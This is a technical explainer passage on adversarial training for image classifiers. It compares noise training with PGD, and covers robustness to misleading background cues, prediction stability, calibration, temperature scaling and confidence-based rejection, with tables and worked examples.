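| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 90.9% | 85.6% | 70.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 96.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% | 79.6% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 97.9% | 82.1% | 94.9% | 79.5% |

PGD training has the best score at both radii, but training on Gaussian noise gets more images right at 0.08 and about the same number at 0.12. The score excludes images the model initially gets wrong, which makes sense for measuring how stable predictions are, and PGD training is clearly best at that. For getting correct answers on noisy images, training on Gaussian noise works at least as well. Training on noise is also much faster. A pass through the training set takes 3 seconds with uniform noise and 30 seconds with PGD.

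PGD training did better against attacks, however, keeping 46.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, while training on uniform noise kept none. A hybrid method that looks for the adversarial example surrounded by the most other errors reached 86.4% clean accuracy and 44.0% under AutoAttack, but took 160 seconds per pass. The only random changes these comparisons tested were noise, so they don't show how the methods perform on fog.

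### When a misleading cue stops working

A network can also fail because a pattern it relied on no longer goes with the class. For example, if most training photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, a network may learn to recognise the water. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analyses what adversarial changes do in such cases. Earlier work found that adversarial training can increase reliance on the misleading cue.

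Their data model has a core feature that always matches the label, like the bird, and a second feature that usually matches it, like the background. They trained a linear classifier, shifted the training data against it, and trained a new classifier on the shifted data. They then tested both classifiers on data in which the second feature matched the label only half the time.

The outcome depended on which feature separated the classes more clearly. Suppose both features have a standard deviation of 1, and the classes are centred at ±2 on the bird feature and ±1 on the background. An ℓ∞ change of 0.5 against the label removes a quarter of the bird's signal and half of the background's, so the new classifier has reason to rely more on the bird. If the background is the clearer feature, the same change gives the classifier reason to rely more on the background.

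When the background was clearer than the bird and almost always matched the label, both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes could lower accuracy on the balanced test data. ℓ∞ changes could raise accuracy when the background matched less often or when the bird was the clearer feature. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they attacked the current classifier at every training step, as ordinary adversarial training does. They used linear classifiers and artificial data with two features, and they note that there is no good way to measure how clearly such features separate the classes in real photographs.

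## What steadier predictions and lower confidence show

In the AugMix and PixMix comparisons, adversarially trained networks changed their predictions less often than standard ones (a lower flip rate), even where they made more mistakes. They were worse calibrated on clean images and better calibrated on corrupted ones. The training objective explains much of both effects. A network can score well on flip rate or calibration without recognising much of what is in an image.

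### Why the answer changes less often

Adversarial training penalises a network if any change inside the ball raises its loss, so ideally the network gives the same answer throughout the ball. Suppose a photograph brightens by three levels per frame, and the network gives the same answer for every change of up to eight levels. The second and third frames differ from the first by three and six levels, so the answer can't change before the fourth frame.

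Many sequences leave the ball sooner. For example, shifting an image by one pixel can change the values beside a sharp edge by 100 levels or more. Outside the ball, the steadiness of predictions depends on how quickly the network's output varies. Croce and colleagues compared networks with the same architecture and found that standard training made them significantly less smooth than robust training did, in both the inner layers and the output.

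A smoother network can be steadier even when it is less confident. Suppose a standard network's top logit leads the second by 6, but moving to the next frame can change that lead by 8, so the prediction may flip. If a robust network's lead is only 2 but the same move changes it by at most 1, the prediction stays the same. This smoothness doesn't extend to every kind of change. In the PixMix appendix, both adversarially trained networks flipped more often than the standard one as images grew brighter.

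### Why confidence falls

The training loss is lower when the network is confident in the correct class everywhere in the ball, but cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a network chooses between two classes and gets 60% of the altered training images right, with nothing to indicate which ones. If its confidence is always 99%, its average loss is 1.85. Lowering its confidence to 60% reduces the loss to 0.67, the lowest possible in this case. A smooth network can't be much more confident on the clean image a few levels away, so it is underconfident on clean images, which it classifies correctly more often than altered ones.

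*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) gives an extreme example with only two possible inputs, 0 and ε. The first always belongs to class A and the second to class B, so a perfect classifier exists for clean data, but an attacker who can change inputs by up to ε can turn either into the other. If 70% of the data are at 0, adversarial training minimizes its loss by giving class A a 70% probability at both points. The network then predicts A for every input and misclassifies the 30% of clean data at ε.

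Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2021) similarly argue in *Calibrated Adversarial Training* that if an attack changes an image so much that its true class changes, training continues with the old label, which is now wrong. ("Calibrated" refers to the changes to the image, not to confidence.) Such wrong labels are unlikely to be the main cause of low confidence on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the closest training images from different classes differ by at least 54 levels in some pixel value. The difficulty of fitting so many altered images seems a likelier cause.

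### Good scores for useless classifiers

A classifier can have steady predictions and low calibration error and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a classifier gives every picture a 10.9% probability of being a frog and a 9.9% probability of being each of the other nine. It is right on only 10% of the pictures, but its prediction never flips, and its calibration error is only 0.9 points, the difference between its 10.9% confidence and its 10% accuracy.

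Clean error reveals the problem with all three classifiers. The Brier score also helps, because it depends on both accuracy and confidence. For each image, it adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. The AUROC for right over wrong answers, another useful measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

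The table compares four imaginary classifiers on ten equally common classes. The last two share any remaining probability equally among the other nine classes.

| Classifier | Clean error | ECE | Brier score | AUROC, right over wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Frog" at 100%, always | 90% | 90 points | 1.80 | 50% |
| 10% for every class | 90% | 0 points | 0.90 | 50% |
| Always 80% confident | 10% | 10 points | 0.20 | 50% |
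| 85% confident when right, 50% when wrong | 10% | 18.5 points | 0.14 | 100% |

The last classifier has a higher calibration error than the one above it but is more useful, because a user could discard all its wrong answers by ignoring predictions below 85% confidence.

This problem also arises in practice. *When the Next Step Is Not One Step* (2026) tests language models that predict the next event in a running program. A constant guess based on how common each event was in training had a better ECE (0.066) than any of the three models, but a worse Brier score (0.822) than the two trained models (0.774 and 0.808).

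Adversarially trained networks are far from these extremes. A network that always gave the same answer would get 99.9% of ImageNet wrong, whereas the ℓ2 network in the PixMix appendix got 37.2% wrong. But the ℓ2 network's low flip rate includes pictures that it misclassifies in every frame, so readers need to consider flip rate alongside accuracy.

### One level of confidence, two accuracies

A network can be underconfident on clean images and well calibrated on corrupted ones even if its confidence doesn't change. In this example, each network has the same confidence on every image.

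| Network | Confidence | Clean accuracy | Clean gap | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95% | 95% | 0 points | 75% | 20 points |
| Adversarially trained | 70% | 85% | 15 points | 75% | 5 points |

Both networks make the same number of mistakes on corrupted images. The adversarially trained one is better calibrated on them because it was underconfident on clean images, and corruption lowered its accuracy towards its confidence. If heavier corruption reduced its accuracy to 50%, it would be overconfident by 20 points. Low confidence therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration under severe corruption, as Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found with traffic signs in heavy rain.

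### What temperature scaling can correct

Temperature scaling divides a network's logits by one number, *T*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that *T* is normally fitted on held-out data, and that a value below 1 corrects underconfidence. Suppose "frog" has a logit of 2 and each of nine other classes has 0, so the network gives "frog" a probability of 45%. With *T* = 0.5, the logit becomes 4 and the probability rises to 86%. The order of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same.

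Croce and colleagues applied temperature scaling to CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Before scaling, the ℓ∞ robust networks had an average ECE of 21% on clean images, compared with 4% for the standard network, and one reached 70%. The best temperature was below 1 for most of the robust networks, which confirms that they were underconfident. Scaling removed much, but not all, of the difference in ECE between the robust networks and the standard one.

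Most ℓ2 robust networks were also underconfident, but two were exceptions to the pattern of worse calibration. One had an ECE of 1.41% before scaling, compared with 3.71% for the standard network, and the other had 1.00% after scaling, compared with 1.11%. Calibration on clean images is therefore often, but not always, worse after adversarial training.

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Kireev and colleagues' best adversarially trained networks were still better calibrated than the standard network after temperature scaling. Expected calibration error was 11.3% for the standard network, 6.7% for the ℓ∞ network and 5.8% for the ℓ2 network.

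Each of these calibration errors is between 55% and 63% of the accuracy that the network lost to corruption, which was 20.5, 10.6 and 10.2 points. The adversarially trained networks' remaining advantage therefore seems to come mostly from losing less accuracy, and there is little sign that their confidence tracks difficulty any better. On ImageNet-100, where ℓ2 training barely reduced the loss of accuracy, its calibration advantage disappeared after scaling.

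*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) criticises the assumption that one temperature suits every level of confidence, and varies the temperature instead. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) cites earlier evidence that images are more likely to be miscalibrated if a small attack can push them across the decision boundary. A 2021 method addresses this by giving those images less certain labels during training.

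Another approach is to correct underconfidence during training. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) argue that adversarial examples reveal overconfidence but that researchers have rarely addressed underconfidence. They use an inverse attack to search for examples that reveal underconfidence, and propose training on both kinds.

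### Robust networks and their standard counterparts

In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) made the largest direct comparison of confidence, between 71 robust networks from RobustBench's ℓ∞ tables and standard networks of the same architectures. They trained the standard CIFAR networks themselves, without extra data. They recorded confidence on clean images and under two attacks, PGD and Square Attack.

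Overconfidence here means the average confidence on wrong answers, and underconfidence means the average shortfall from 100% on right answers. The robust networks were consistently less overconfident. But any method that lowers confidence on every input will reduce overconfidence by this definition, and a classifier that gives every class 10% would score almost perfectly.

The paper also reports much lower calibration errors for the robust CIFAR-10 networks.

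| Images | Standard networks, mean ECE | Robust networks, mean ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| PGD | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Square Attack | 0.66 | 0.21 |

If the standard networks are overconfident, their clean figure can't be an ordinary ECE. Most of them classify about 95% of clean images correctly, so overconfidence can add at most about 0.05 to the ECE. The other 0.62 would have to come from extreme underconfidence, which contradicts the paper's plots and conclusions. A different version of the score, such as the gap in the worst bin, could be that high. The robust networks' 0.19 is close to the 21% that Croce and colleagues found for theirs, but their standard network had an ECE of only 4%, so it was better calibrated than the robust one, the opposite of the result here.

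The standard networks were not always strong on clean images. The standard WideResNet-70-16 reached only 87.91% clean accuracy, while a robust network with the same design, trained on extra data, reached 91.10%.

The paper's AUROC scores for telling right answers from wrong ones are easier to interpret. The table covers two architectures, each with a standard and a robust network.

| Network | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
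|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, standard | 89.6% | 9.4% | 83.5% |
| PreActResNet-18, robust | 85.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, standard | 93.3% | 27.8% | 90.8% |
| WideResNet-28-10, robust | 88.5% | 96.4% | 98.2% |

On clean images, the standard networks' confidence was a better guide to which answers were right than the robust networks'. Under PGD attack, the standard networks were usually more confident when wrong than when right. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the robust networks' confidence was generally the better guide, except under fog and changes in brightness, contrast or saturation.

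Grabinski and colleagues caution that robust networks aren't always better calibrated, especially on clean data. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) found that the result depends on which networks one compares. For three ImageNet architectures from the 2022 study, robust networks again had a lower ECE (0.09 compared with 0.27). But across 11 pairs that included newer convolutional networks and transformers, adversarial training slightly worsened a combined calibration score, from 0.0056 to 0.0068. The evidence for that increase is weak (*p* < 0.2).

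The 0.27 may also reflect the particular weights tested. In the same table, Hesse and colleagues report an average ECE of 0.04 for five standard ResNets, including two of the same three architectures.

### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training tries to keep the correct answer throughout the ball. Stutz and colleagues instead train the network to become uncertain as an attack moves the image away from the original, so that it can decline to answer. Each training batch is half clean and half attacked:

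1. For the attacked half, use PGD to find the change *δ* that gives the highest confidence in any wrong class.
2. Calculate λ = (1 − ‖*δ*‖∞/ε)¹⁰, which falls from 1 at the original image to 0 at the edge of the ball.
3. Set the target to a mixture of the correct label, with weight λ, and equal probabilities for all classes, with weight 1 − λ.
4. Train on the attacked images with these targets and on the clean images with their usual labels.

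With ten classes, the target for the correct class is 100% on the clean image, 41% a tenth of the way to the edge, and almost exactly 10% from halfway onwards. The method also solves the two-point example, because the target for an attacked input is now equal probabilities instead of the opposite label. The network gives class A 85% at 0 and class B 65% at ε, so it classifies all the clean data correctly.

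At test time, the network rejects images it classifies with confidence below a threshold, which is set to keep 99% of the clean images it classifies correctly. The table gives error rates for small residual networks on CIFAR-10. Every column except the first includes only accepted images.

| Training | Clean, no rejection | Clean | ℓ∞ attack, 0.03 | ℓ2 attack, 2 | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
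| Standard | 8.3% | 7.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 12.3% |
| Adversarial | 19.4% | 18.3% | 59.9% | 98.3% | 19.6% |
| Confidence-calibrated | 10.1% | 6.7% | 68.4% | 52.2% | 8.5% |

The new method recovered most of the lost clean accuracy and did much better against the ℓ2 attack, which neither adversarial method had trained on, but worse against the ℓ∞ attack used in training. It usually resists attacks by rejecting the image, which is little help to someone who needs every image classified. The figures for corrupted images leave out how many the network rejected, so 8.5% isn't comparable with ordinary error rates on CIFAR-10-C.

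The method is also harder to test. On a set of house-number images, the best single attack run produced an error rate of 23.6%, but combining seven attacks with many restarts raised it to 39.1%. For an adversarially trained network, the error rate rose only from 52.1% to 56.0%. Testing with one attack would have greatly overstated the new method's advantage.

### Confidence when a network may decline to answer

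In selective classification, a network rejects the images it is least confident about. Its success depends more on how well its confidence ranks the images than on calibration. If it answers only the 80% it is most confident about, its error rate depends on how many of its mistakes fall in the other 20%. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared recent adversarial training methods in this way, using the same architectures and augmentations for each. Several methods raised robust accuracy but ranked their errors worse, so more of their mistakes under attack came with high confidence.

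Evidential adversarial training makes the network output an amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the new total gives the probabilities. With three classes and evidence of 8, 1 and 0, the values become 9, 2 and 1, and the probabilities are 75%, 17% and 8%. Values of 90, 20 and 10 would give the same probabilities but represent much more evidence.

During training, PGD searches for the change that most disturbs these values, and the loss penalises the difference between their clean and attacked versions. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10, the method achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and ranking than earlier methods, averaged over clean images and AutoAttack. Sournac and colleagues acknowledge theoretical work suggesting that such evidence may not measure uncertainty faithfully, but note that it often ranks predictions well in practice.
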